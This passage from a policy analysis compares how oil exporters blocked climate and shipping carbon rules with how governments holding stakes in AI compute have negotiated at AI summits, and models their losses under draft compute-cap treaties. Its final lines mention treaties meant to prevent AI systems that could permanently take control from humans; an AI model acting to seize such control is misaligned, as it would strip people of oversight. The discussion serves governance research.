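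The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions and eight delegations absent. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* reports that China and India voted for the delay, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained. S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025) describes the majority as slim. The motion would have failed if five governments had switched from voting for it to voting against it.

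Adjournment needed a simple majority, or 54 of the 106 votes cast. Adoption needed two-thirds, which would have been 71 votes if the same 106 countries had voted. The 49 governments that wanted to continue were 22 short of that. The comparison is rough because only parties to the relevant part of MARPOL could have voted on adoption. Some of the framework's supporters may also have preferred a delay to a defeat.

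Whether a state owned oil did not determine which side it took. Brazil, which controls the oil company Petrobras, publicly supported the framework before the vote. Liberia, which has a huge ship registry and no significant oil industry, opposed it.

It is hard to tell how many votes the American threats changed. Support had been lukewarm even in April, before the campaign reached its height, and governments had ordinary reasons to hesitate, since clean marine fuels are scarce and expensive. But some changed position again once no binding decision was imminent. *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*, from UCL's Shipping and Oceans Research Group, reports that 59 states accepted the original framework as the basis for further work in the spring of 2026. Five of these had voted for the adjournment, and ten had abstained or taken no position. Two states moved the other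 way. A proposal from Argentina and others, with no carbon price, attracted 24 supporters. One would expect this pattern if threats had silenced some supporters in October, but it could also arise because a speech commits a government to less than a vote does.

### The shipping talks in late 2026

The IMO had set aside 4 December 2026 for adoption of the Net-Zero Framework. A working group met the week before and failed to agree on a text. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026) reports that Japan and Singapore led informal talks there, and that some governments objected even to formally recognising the summary. On the first morning of the main session, the IMO gave the reserved day to its regular committee, so there would be no vote, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

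The United States had continued to press the flag states. Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, told the Financial Times that she had warned them of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original proposal. The threat extended to sanctions on ships and cargo, according to MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026). Flag states were a sensible target because, under the tonnage rule, a few states with large registries can matter more than dozens with small ones.

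The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, gave a different reason for not voting. He argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity would make it harder to write guidelines and check compliance later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). An organisation that can vote may still choose not to when it needs the outvoted members to carry out the decision.

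The committee instead approved a three-page outline with no legal text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes. The outline replaces the two sets of targets with one, which would split into two at an unspecified later date. It also lets shipping companies invest in clean projects, and earn a return on them, instead of paying into the fund. A group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed the investment option. A delegate told Carbon Brief that the money would go to profitable projects and that small island states would benefit last.

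The rules would now take effect in 2029, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Most countries still backed the main features of the original design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). Countries will negotiate again in April and October 2027, and the session that Saudi Arabia adjourned could resume on 15 October, almost exactly two years after the adjournment. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that the United States led the opposition alongside Saudi Arabia and other oil producers, and large flag states joined them.

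Voting got a carbon price for ships much closer to adoption than three decades of climate talks had. It also meant that opponents at the IMO needed dozens of governments on their side, whereas two or three determined delegations can be enough to block agreement at a COP. Saudi Arabia proposed the motion, but it could hardly have threatened the world's shipping nations with tariffs and sanctions on its own.

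### A voting rule that nobody has used

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a stronger rule. Once the treaty covers a chemical, the parties can speed up its phase-out by a two-thirds vote if the majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the industrial ones. The new timetable binds every party six months after formal notice, without ratification, so a government that refuses to comply has to leave the treaty or break it.

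Industrial countries originally agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known of these chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline forward to 1996. They made both changes by consensus and have never voted on such an adjustment.

The rule may still have helped, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle while it can still get something in return. In a small example from the climate talks, governments could not agree in May 2012 on who should chair the negotiations that later produced the Paris Agreement. The rules allow votes to elect officers, and the South African ambassador running the meeting, Nozipho Mxakato-Diseko, threatened to hold one. The governments then agreed to appoint two co-chairs.

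But the ozone treaty had other advantages. A handful of companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest had substitutes to sell. A fund paid developing countries' extra costs. Hardly any government depended on CFCs for its budget, so none had as much to lose as Saudi Arabia does from lower oil sales.

Gulf states did resist a later extension of the protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm the ozone layer but warm the climate. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. North American and small island governments first proposed one in 2009, but opponents, including India and Saudi Arabia, delayed formal negotiations until 2015. The parties agreed on the amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016, after giving the Gulf states, India, Pakistan, Iran and Iraq until 2028 to freeze their use of HFCs, four years longer than most developing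 countries.

A voting rule did not prevent years of procedural delay, even over a limit that threatened to raise the cost of air conditioning rather than reduce oil income. The opponents eventually settled in return for more time to comply. The US Senate, usually an obstacle to climate treaties, approved the Kigali Amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, with support from American chemical manufacturers.

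### Plastics

Nearly all plastic comes from oil and gas, and Saudi Aramco owns 70 percent of SABIC, one of the world's largest chemical companies. In 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. The draft rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. At the second session, in Paris in 2023, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, India and others objected to the voting rule, and the argument took almost two of the session's five days. Delegates recorded that they disagreed about the rule and went on without using it, much as the climate negotiators had done with draft rule 42.

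The main dispute is whether the treaty should limit plastic production or only deal with waste. More than 100 countries supported a global production target in Busan, South Korea, in late 2024, but oil and petrochemical producers refused, and the talks missed their deadline. A further session in Geneva in August 2025 also failed. By then the United States had joined the opponents and urged other governments to reject production limits. Many governments that wanted a strong treaty also contributed to the collapse by rejecting the chair's first draft for leaving out production limits.

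The chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, resigned that autumn. Delegates met for one day in February 2026 to elect Julio Cordano of Chile in his place, and left the text for a later session.

Consensus gave the producers more power, but voting might not have produced a limit either. If about 180 countries had voted in Busan, a two-thirds majority would have needed 120, and somewhat more than 100 were known to support a limit. The biggest producers could also have declined to join the treaty. A production cap without China, the United States and Saudi Arabia would leave most of the world's new plastics factories free to expand. Members would then have to use their power as customers, for instance by restricting imports from non-members.

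### Leaving the room

Supporters of a fossil-fuel roadmap have already formed the Santa Marta coalition outside the COP. Opponents cannot block its agenda or texts, but the coalition cannot bind a government that does not join or keep a member such as Colombia from leaving.

In Antalya, opponents responded by trying to keep the coalition's work out of the treaty. On the last Saturday, developing-country negotiators from several blocs, including the Arab Group, met the Australian minister in charge of the negotiations. Some warned that they could not join a consensus on any decision that mentioned voluntary initiatives, a category that includes Brazil's roadmap. Chatterjee and Kung report that one negotiator suggested the presidency issue its own declaration, as long as the formal decision included only what everyone accepted. Another asked the presidency to stop producing overarching political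 decisions. A declaration would have publicized the roadmap without giving it any standing in later negotiations.

A coalition of importing countries could affect oil exporters without their consent. If enough importers switch to electric cars, Saudi Arabia loses sales whether or not it takes part in the coalition's talks. The EU already charges for the carbon in some imports, such as steel and cement, and for emissions from large ships that use its ports. Opponents then take the dispute back to the UN, as in Antalya, where many developing countries complained that the draft pact did too little about the EU's import charge. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants a future IMO scheme to replace regional charges so that nobody pays twice. The chamber supported the net-zero framework partly because regional rules are the likely alternative.

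### Changing the COP's own rule

The COP is unlikely to adopt a voting rule, because doing so would ordinarily require consensus. Petri and Karlas (2025) reached this conclusion in *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny* from 109 Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports, 57 government speeches and submissions, and five interviews. They also found an argument for keeping consensus. It gives the talks legitimacy because nobody can simply disregard a small country, and many developing countries do not trust richer ones enough to give up that protection.

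Amending the convention, as Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed, would not need consensus, but if all 198 parties voted, 50 opponents could defeat the amendment. The Arab Group and the Like-Minded Developing Countries together had about 39 countries on the Brazilian list in Belém, so they would need about 11 more. If the amendment passed, each government would still have to ratify it separately. Depledge points out that the COP could then have some parties that accepted majority decisions and others that did not.

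Smaller changes are more likely to be adopted. Petri and Karlas think shorter agendas and more help for small delegations are realistic. Fewer agenda items would also make it harder to hold one subject back until another has caught up, which was the most common Saudi tactic in Flisnes's count. But the parties would have to agree on which items to drop, and oil exporters would be reluctant to lose the item on response measures.

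The COP agenda still includes the item on decision-making that Russia obtained after the deadlock in Bonn. Annual consultations on it had become a formality by 2024. The parties again failed to conclude it in Antalya, according to Chatterjee and Kung. Under draft rule 16, unfinished items pass automatically to the next conference, so Russia's complaint about being overruled in 2012 will be on the agenda again in 2027.

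## How states with public stakes in AI have negotiated so far

Oil exporters in the climate talks have had concrete limits to fight, such as the Kyoto caps and the proposed carbon price on ships. Governments with public stakes in AI have had far less to object to. Since 2023 they have negotiated over declarations, a scientific panel and a hotline, none of which would have capped the training of AI models. The governments that own the most AI mostly did not resist these mild steps. The United States, where private companies own nearly all of the AI industry, has resisted the most.

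### What governments own

A government can acquire a public stake in AI in several ways.

| Form | Example | What the government could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign-fund equity | Saudi Arabia's PIF launched the AI company Humain in May 2025 | The value of the company |
| State-owned data centre | The EU and German governments paid for JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich that opened in 2025 | Mainly the use of the machine, which earns little |
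| Shares in a chip company | The US government agreed in August 2025 to take about 10 percent of Intel | The value of the shares |
| Subsidy | The United States awarded up to $6.6 billion to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for factories in Arizona | Expected taxes and jobs |
| Loan | The US energy department lent $1 billion in 2025 to restart a nuclear reactor whose power Microsoft will buy | Whatever the borrower fails to repay |
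| Guarantee | A 2025 law lets Japan guarantee bank loans to makers of advanced chips, such as Rapidus | The guaranteed sum if the borrower defaults |

Subsidies create the weakest stake, because a government that has paid a grant cannot lose the same money again. But a grant can become a more lasting stake, as it did when the US government bought Intel shares with $8.9 billion that it had already awarded the company but not yet paid. American companies pay 21 percent federal tax on their profits. By the formula used earlier for Equinor and Aramco, the purchase therefore raised the government's loss on each dollar of profit that Intel loses from 21 cents to about 29 (0.21 + 0.79 × 0.10). The shares cost less than 0.2 percent of a year's federal revenue.

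Gulf states now use oil income to buy compute. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who heads the Saudi government, chairs both the state fund PIF and the AI company Humain. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs the AI company G42 and the AI investment fund MGX. Abu Dhabi's state fund Mubadala holds shares in G42, and the two founded MGX in 2024. MGX has bought shares in OpenAI and xAI, so a limit on training runs in Texas or Tennessee would cost Abu Dhabi money. Both countries have put the same people in charge of AI investments and national policy, much as the UAE put the head of its oil company in charge of COP28.

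The Gulf states own their data centres but depend on American chips, which they cannot import without a US licence. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to Humain and G42. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the "sovereign AI" that technology companies now sell to governments with the concessions under which foreign companies once ran Middle Eastern oilfields. A government that depends on US licences has a reason to avoid quarrels with Washington, whatever it thinks of limits on AI.

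China's stakes are older and broader. Its finance ministry and state banks own most of a national chip fund that raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. The state also controls the country's three big telecom operators, which run AI data centres. But many of the best-known Chinese models come from private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, was one of the first investors in Mistral, the country's leading AI developer. Nvidia and Microsoft are among the largest holdings of Norway's wealth fund.

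These examples are small next to what private companies own. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that companies held about 80 percent of the computing power in its sample of AI supercomputers, up from 40 percent in 2019. JUPITER has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Before it opened, xAI had already installed some 200,000 chips of a similar generation at one site in Memphis. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the United States had roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

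### Four summits

The first AI safety summit took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE, endorsed a declaration there. They warned of potentially catastrophic harm from the most capable models and promised to meet again, and three more summits followed.

| Summit | Main text | United States | China |
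|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Recognised serious risks from frontier models | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Promised to work out thresholds for severe risk | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Called for open, inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Endorsed voluntary cooperation and wider access | Signed | Signed |

The AI Seoul Summit came closest to discussing limits. Ministers from 27 countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, joined the EU in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They agreed to identify the point at which a model's risks would become severe. The press described this as setting red lines, although Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* found that the statement lacked specificity.

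Sixteen companies went further at the same summit, promising not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. They included G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government. Two organisations with public money behind them thus accepted a limit on frontier models in principle, though nobody could enforce it.

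At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement. Britain said the text offered too little clarity on global governance and national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. The US government bought its stake in Intel six months later, so that stake cannot have caused the US refusal. The previous administration, which also held no Intel shares, had signed at Bletchley and Seoul.

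The United States returned as a signatory in New Delhi because the declaration required very little. Fortune (2026) found the week much stronger on investment than on binding commitments. The declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and sets no limit on training or release. Its signatories include 87 countries, among them Russia and every state discussed here.

### The UN panel and dialogue

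The UN General Assembly decided in 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In February 2026, the United States requested a recorded vote on appointing the panel's 40 members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against. They might have held up the panel for years under the consensus rule used in climate talks.

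The American delegate objected on grounds of sovereignty, called the panel and the dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate, and said the UN should not regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. A week later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It seems to have objected less to discussing AI with other governments than to giving an international body any authority over AI.

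China asked the panel to treat as a core issue capacity-building, which means helping countries that lack AI skills and infrastructure. Neither Saudi Arabia nor the UAE voted against the panel. State ownership came up once, when Ukraine objected to the Russian nominee partly because he managed a leading state-owned bank. The Ukrainian delegate called this a potential conflict of interest and abstained.

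The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July. All 193 member states could attend, and the United States sent a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the written consultations beforehand, while most other groups ranked safety first. That ranking is understandable for countries with no frontier developers, which worry more immediately about being left out. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) similarly describes the dialogue as a meeting about the widening gap between the AI superpowers and everyone else.

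The panel's chairs declined to recommend policies, to avoid politicising its evidence. The dialogue did not negotiate any limits.

China and the United States have been gathering partners outside the UN. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The American initiative, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by then, including the UAE, which had joined in January. In June the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Neither China's organization nor Pax Silica asks its members to restrain their own development of AI.

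### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China have come closest to holding talks on limits. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, and the public account of the meeting mentioned "standard guardrails". The Next Web pointed out that the governments had not agreed on what the guardrails would cover and had signed no text.

In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the leading AI companies to slow development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI also called for a slowdown to let safety measures catch up. Trump responded that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States totally rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l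 regulation on AI* (2026) reports. A week later he and a group of AI executives signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews.

At the same time, his officials were negotiating with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal left out American controls on chip exports. The two leaders agreed to set up the channel when they met in Washington later that month, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. The two sides planned to hold a dialogue on "superintelligence" in November and share methods for testing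 models there, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement would limit how armies use AI but would not stop either country from training a more capable model. Bessent added that American laboratories had to keep their lead.

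In a speech in Shenzhen the same day, Trump said that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), he then said, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026), which carried another news agency's report, has "globalist" instead of "robust". If he said "globalist", he was rejecting international rules in particular, as he had at the UN, whereas "robust" would mean he was rejecting strict rules of any kind.

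Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China's economic planning agency had said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The Chinese government is preparing stricter rules for an industry it has invested in heavily. But a government can accept a domestic law more easily than a treaty, because it can change its own laws.

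### Stake and stance compared

If public ownership made governments resist limits, the Gulf states and China should have been the most difficult participants and the United States among the easiest.

| State | Main public stakes | Conduct in AI talks up to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | Signed at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi |
| UAE | MGX, part of G42 | Signed at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi |
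| China | Chip funds, telecom operators' data centres | Signed at every summit except Seoul, agreed to an incident channel |
| Japan | Support for Rapidus | Signed at all four summits, promoted a voluntary code for developers |
| France | Part of Mistral, a share in EU supercomputers | Signed at all four summits, tried to soften EU rules in 2023 |
| United States | About 10 percent of Intel, some loans | Refused in Paris, voted against the UN panel, signed the other three declarations |

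The table shows nearly the opposite of that prediction, but it is weak evidence against an ownership effect. Saudi Arabia signed at Bletchley and Seoul before Humain existed, so New Delhi is the only one of these summits it attended as Humain's owner. The table also understates the American stake, because the US government taxes the profits of the world's largest AI companies whether or not it owns their shares.

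France comes closest to the petrostate pattern. In November 2023, in the final weeks of negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, on which other products are built, and proposed codes of conduct instead. France had a small public stake in Mistral, which was lobbying against the rules. But Germany and Italy took the same position without owning any of Mistral, and the French government said it wanted to keep European companies competitive, which would have concerned it even if Mistral had been fully private. The three governments lost most of the argument. The act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable models, and further duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it does not cap training.

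The EU has since softened the act in another area. In 2026 it postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months.

### Rivalry, ideology and lobbying

Rivalry with China explains American policy better than public ownership does. In December 2025 Trump said that the government would take 25 percent of the revenue from Nvidia's sales of its H200 chip to China. That charge resembles an oil royalty and gave the treasury an interest in maximising those sales. Yet Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy. That month the Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese customers from renting American chips in other countries' data centres. The government gave up possible income to hold back a competitor, a trade-off Saudi Arabia has rarely had to consider with oil.

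Rivalry can also lead to cooperation. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* argues that Beijing fears American companies will develop powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. That fear gives China a reason to support rules on misuse and crisis communication. But China also hopes that AI agents will let it leap ahead, so it has reason to avoid rules that would slow it down.

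The change in American policy between 2024 and 2025 followed an election, as several reversals on climate policy had. Trump's hostility to international bodies goes well beyond AI, and his government sent nobody to COP31 either. But a general dislike of regulation doesn't explain everything his administration has done. An executive order in June 2026 ruled out compulsory licensing and asked developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to new models. Yet that same summer, governments in Pax Silica were seeking reassurance about their access to American AI because Washington had held up the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5. The administration will restrict private companies when it makes the decision itself, but it objects to letting others decide.

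The effect of lobbying is harder to judge because the companies disagree. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the dangers that Amodei, Altman and Musk were warning about. *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Trump took advice from Huang and from David Sacks, a former White House official, and wanted unfettered development to outpace China and fuel the American economy. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Huang sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left at the White House lunch in September.

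By mid-November Huang was no longer Nvidia's chief executive. The government tightened the chip controls that Nvidia disliked, but Trump kept rejecting international regulation in much the same words. This suggests that Huang had more influence over chip exports than over Trump's view of treaties, although a few weeks is a short time to see a change.

AI companies have not needed a government shareholder to gain access to world leaders. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral joined the G7 leaders for a working lunch in France in June 2026. The French president invited the companies, whereas the chair of the early climate talks had barred oil lobbyists from the floor. State ownership is therefore less of an advantage in AI diplomacy than it was for Saudi oil officials in the climate talks.

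Fear of falling behind is the most convincing explanation for smaller countries' emphasis on capacity-building and for the popularity of the New Delhi text, which promised wider access to AI. This fear also matters to governments near the frontier, but there it is hard to distinguish from military rivalry because American officials refer to economic and strategic competition together.

The reasons that the American delegate and Trump gave at the UN don't depend on public investment. Oil exporters, by contrast, openly asked for compensation for lost oil income. A government might not disclose a financial motive, particularly if its investments are a small part of its budget.

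### Nothing yet to refuse

An owner of AI compute loses almost nothing by signing a voluntary declaration. In the earlier model of obstruction, the loss L is then close to zero, and obstruction brings only the diplomatic cost C. Owners and non-owners should both sign, and nearly all did. Their signatures therefore cannot show how the same governments would respond to a treaty that left their data centres partly idle. Researchers have drafted such treaties, but none of the summits or UN meetings took one up.

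The early climate talks make it slightly more informative that countries with investments in compute signed the New Delhi declaration quietly. Oil exporters secured a clause on fossil-fuel income in the 1992 climate convention, even though it set no binding caps. The New Delhi declaration contains no similar protection for countries that have invested in compute. Either their governments do not yet expect limits that would hurt them, or they trust the United States to prevent any. A Saudi delegate who wanted to avoid blame would have had little reason to speak up in February 2026, when the Americans were already objecting.

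Few meetings are scheduled that could show more clearly how states with public stakes in AI negotiate. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. The Global Dialogue will hold its second session in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not mandated any sessions after that.

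## Where the comparison between oil and AI compute holds and where it fails

Owners of compute have not yet faced a limit in AI talks that would cause them substantial losses, so we have to predict their response by comparing their incentives with those of oil exporters. In the earlier model, a government gains from obstructing a treaty when p(L − B − S) − C is above zero, where L is its loss under the treaty, B the value of the harm prevented, S any compensation, p the chance that obstruction works and C the diplomatic cost. Oil and compute differ on all five terms, and some of the differences make a compute owner more likely to obstruct.

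### What a government could lose

Oil brought the Saudi government about $162 billion in 2025, more than half of its revenue. No government earns close to that from compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. If Saudi Arabia hosted all of Anthropic's computing at no cost, it would still need about three more customers of that size to replace its oil revenue.

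Compute is also less likely to produce rent. Saudi oil is profitable because it is cheap to pump, and nobody can move the oilfields. Yew and colleagues see this as a limit of their own analogy between AI and oil. They note that foreign companies went to the Middle East to buy access to a resource, whereas AI companies come to sell one that they say any country can grow. Any government with money, electricity and an American licence can buy the same chips, so competition should hold down what each owner earns. Suppliers also take part of the gain when compute is scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that server makers raised their prices in early 2026 by much more than their component costs rose.

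The biggest difference in L comes from how long the asset lasts. The earlier example had an oil exporter losing $20 billion a year for 30 years, at a present cost of $307 billion. If a chip lasts five years, the same yearly loss has a present cost of

L = 20 × (1 − 1.05⁻⁵) / 0.05 ≈ $87 billion

With the same $50 billion in benefits and $1 billion in diplomatic costs as before, obstruction is worthwhile if its chance of success is greater than 1 in 37, compared with 1 in 250 for the oil exporter.

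Analysts disagree about whether five years is right. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, argued that used chips would sell for too little to support a life of five or six years. It predicted that Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip would become uneconomic wherever electricity was short once the next generation was widely available. But SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has since found that the price of a one-year H100 rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, and a few signed up for another four years. Alpine Macro, a research firm, estimates that better software can make a five-year-old chip two to three times as fast as it was when new (Fortune, 2025).

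One good year for old chips does not show how long chips will usually last, because a shortage can end. But the present cost is less than half the figure for oil whether chips last three years ($54 billion) or eight ($129 billion).

### If the state keeps buying chips

A government might object that it does not intend to leave the business after five years. It will keep replacing its chips, so a treaty could cost it 30 years of income, as with oil.

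The objection leaves out the cost of replacing the chips. Chips that earn $20 billion a year for five years are worth $87 billion on the day they start work. If their replacements also cost $87 billion, a treaty that prevents the government from buying them costs it nothing, because it can earn the same return elsewhere. The government loses only the profit it would have made above that return. Suppose each set of chips costs $72 billion, so that every purchase brings a gain of almost $15 billion. Five more purchases, one every five years, are then worth about $37 billion today. With the $87 billion from the chips already installed, the total loss is $124 billion.

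An oil exporter that cuts production saves little compared with the revenue it loses. When a barrel sells for $69 and costs $10 to produce, leaving it in the ground saves only the $10.

A state that keeps its AI chips but buys no more can quickly lose its share of the world's capacity. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. Raw computing power grew 2.6 times. A state that began the year with 10 percent of the agent capacity and bought nothing would have ended it with about 2 percent. No oil exporter's share of world reserves shrinks that fast. Epoch AI also estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, the same performance would cost about 14 percent of its original price after five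 years.

This constant need to spend affects governments differently. A state that has just finished a large data centre might welcome a freeze, since it would no longer have to keep spending to hold its position. The objection is strongest for governments that own little compute now and expect to own much more, because they would see a freeze as a permanent disadvantage.

### Shares, taxes and full ownership

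Few governments own compute outright, and a small shareholding adds little to what they would already lose in tax revenue if profits fell. The American government's stake of about 10 percent in Intel raised its share of any lost profit only from 21 to 29 percent. If a company with a similar government stake lost $20 billion a year in profit for five years, the present value of the government's loss would be $25 billion, compared with $18 billion if it held no shares.

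The difference is much larger for a company that the state owns entirely, for example through a sovereign wealth fund. With an ordinary tax rate of 20 percent, the state bears the whole loss while it owns the company and only a fifth of it after selling. The Saudi government would keep more than half of its income from Aramco even if it sold every share, because oil companies also pay royalties and a special tax. Compute companies pay neither, so ownership should matter more for a state-owned AI company than for a national oil company.

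### Which limits would strand compute

Climate treaties reduce demand for oil, and oil has few large uses that don't involve burning it. Compute has many uses besides training frontier models, so L depends on what an agreement prohibits. Two published draft treaties use the same number but would affect owners very differently.

The stricter draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), proposes to ban the development, possession and use of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations but let people keep using existing models. It would also require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and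 move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored facilities.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Miotti's draft would make running the model illegal, while the later draft would allow a data centre to keep selling access to it.

| Limit | Effect on chips already installed | Closest equivalent for oil |
|---|---|---|
| No new training above a threshold | They keep earning by running existing models | A ban on one use of oil, with the others untouched |
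| No use of models above the threshold | They can run only smaller models, probably for less money | A ban on burning oil in cars |
| No production of new chips | They become scarcer and may rise in value | An OPEC production limit |
| Removal of existing chips | They lose everything | An order to leave reserves in the ground |

Much of the world's compute is already used for work that a cap on frontier training would not restrict. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to smaller developers, openly available models, video generation and social media recommendations. The five developers also use many of their own chips to serve customers. Stan (2026), in *China's AI industry is moving from models to agents*, cites a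 report from the state-controlled operator China Telecom, which expects inference, or running finished models, to make up 80 percent of China's compute market by 2029.

A cap would release the chips now used for training, and their owners would compete for inference customers. If training took a third of the world's chips, moving them all to inference would increase the supply of inference chips by half, and rental prices might fall. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that inference capacity is already more than tripling each year, so an increase of half equals less than five months of normal growth. It also finds that demand appears to be growing much faster than capacity. If that continued, the market would absorb the extra chips quickly.

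Demand might not keep growing under a cap, because some of the growth comes from better models. Customers who have automated everything that today's models can do would have less reason to rent more chips. A cap would also hurt shareholders in AI developers more than owners of data centres, since investors value developers largely for the models they are expected to build. Abu Dhabi's fund MGX, which owns shares in OpenAI and xAI, would probably lose more than a state that only rents out chips.

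Oil exporters never had the chance to support a climate treaty that left most of their sales alone. Compute owners might get that chance with an AI treaty, and a limit on new chips could even make them richer.

### When the owner is also a victim

Climate change will harm Saudi Arabia slowly, and no single COP decision makes much difference to the amount of harm. Scher and colleagues want to prevent something faster, the creation of AI systems that could permanently take control away from humans. A government that owned the data centres would be no safer from such systems than anyone else.

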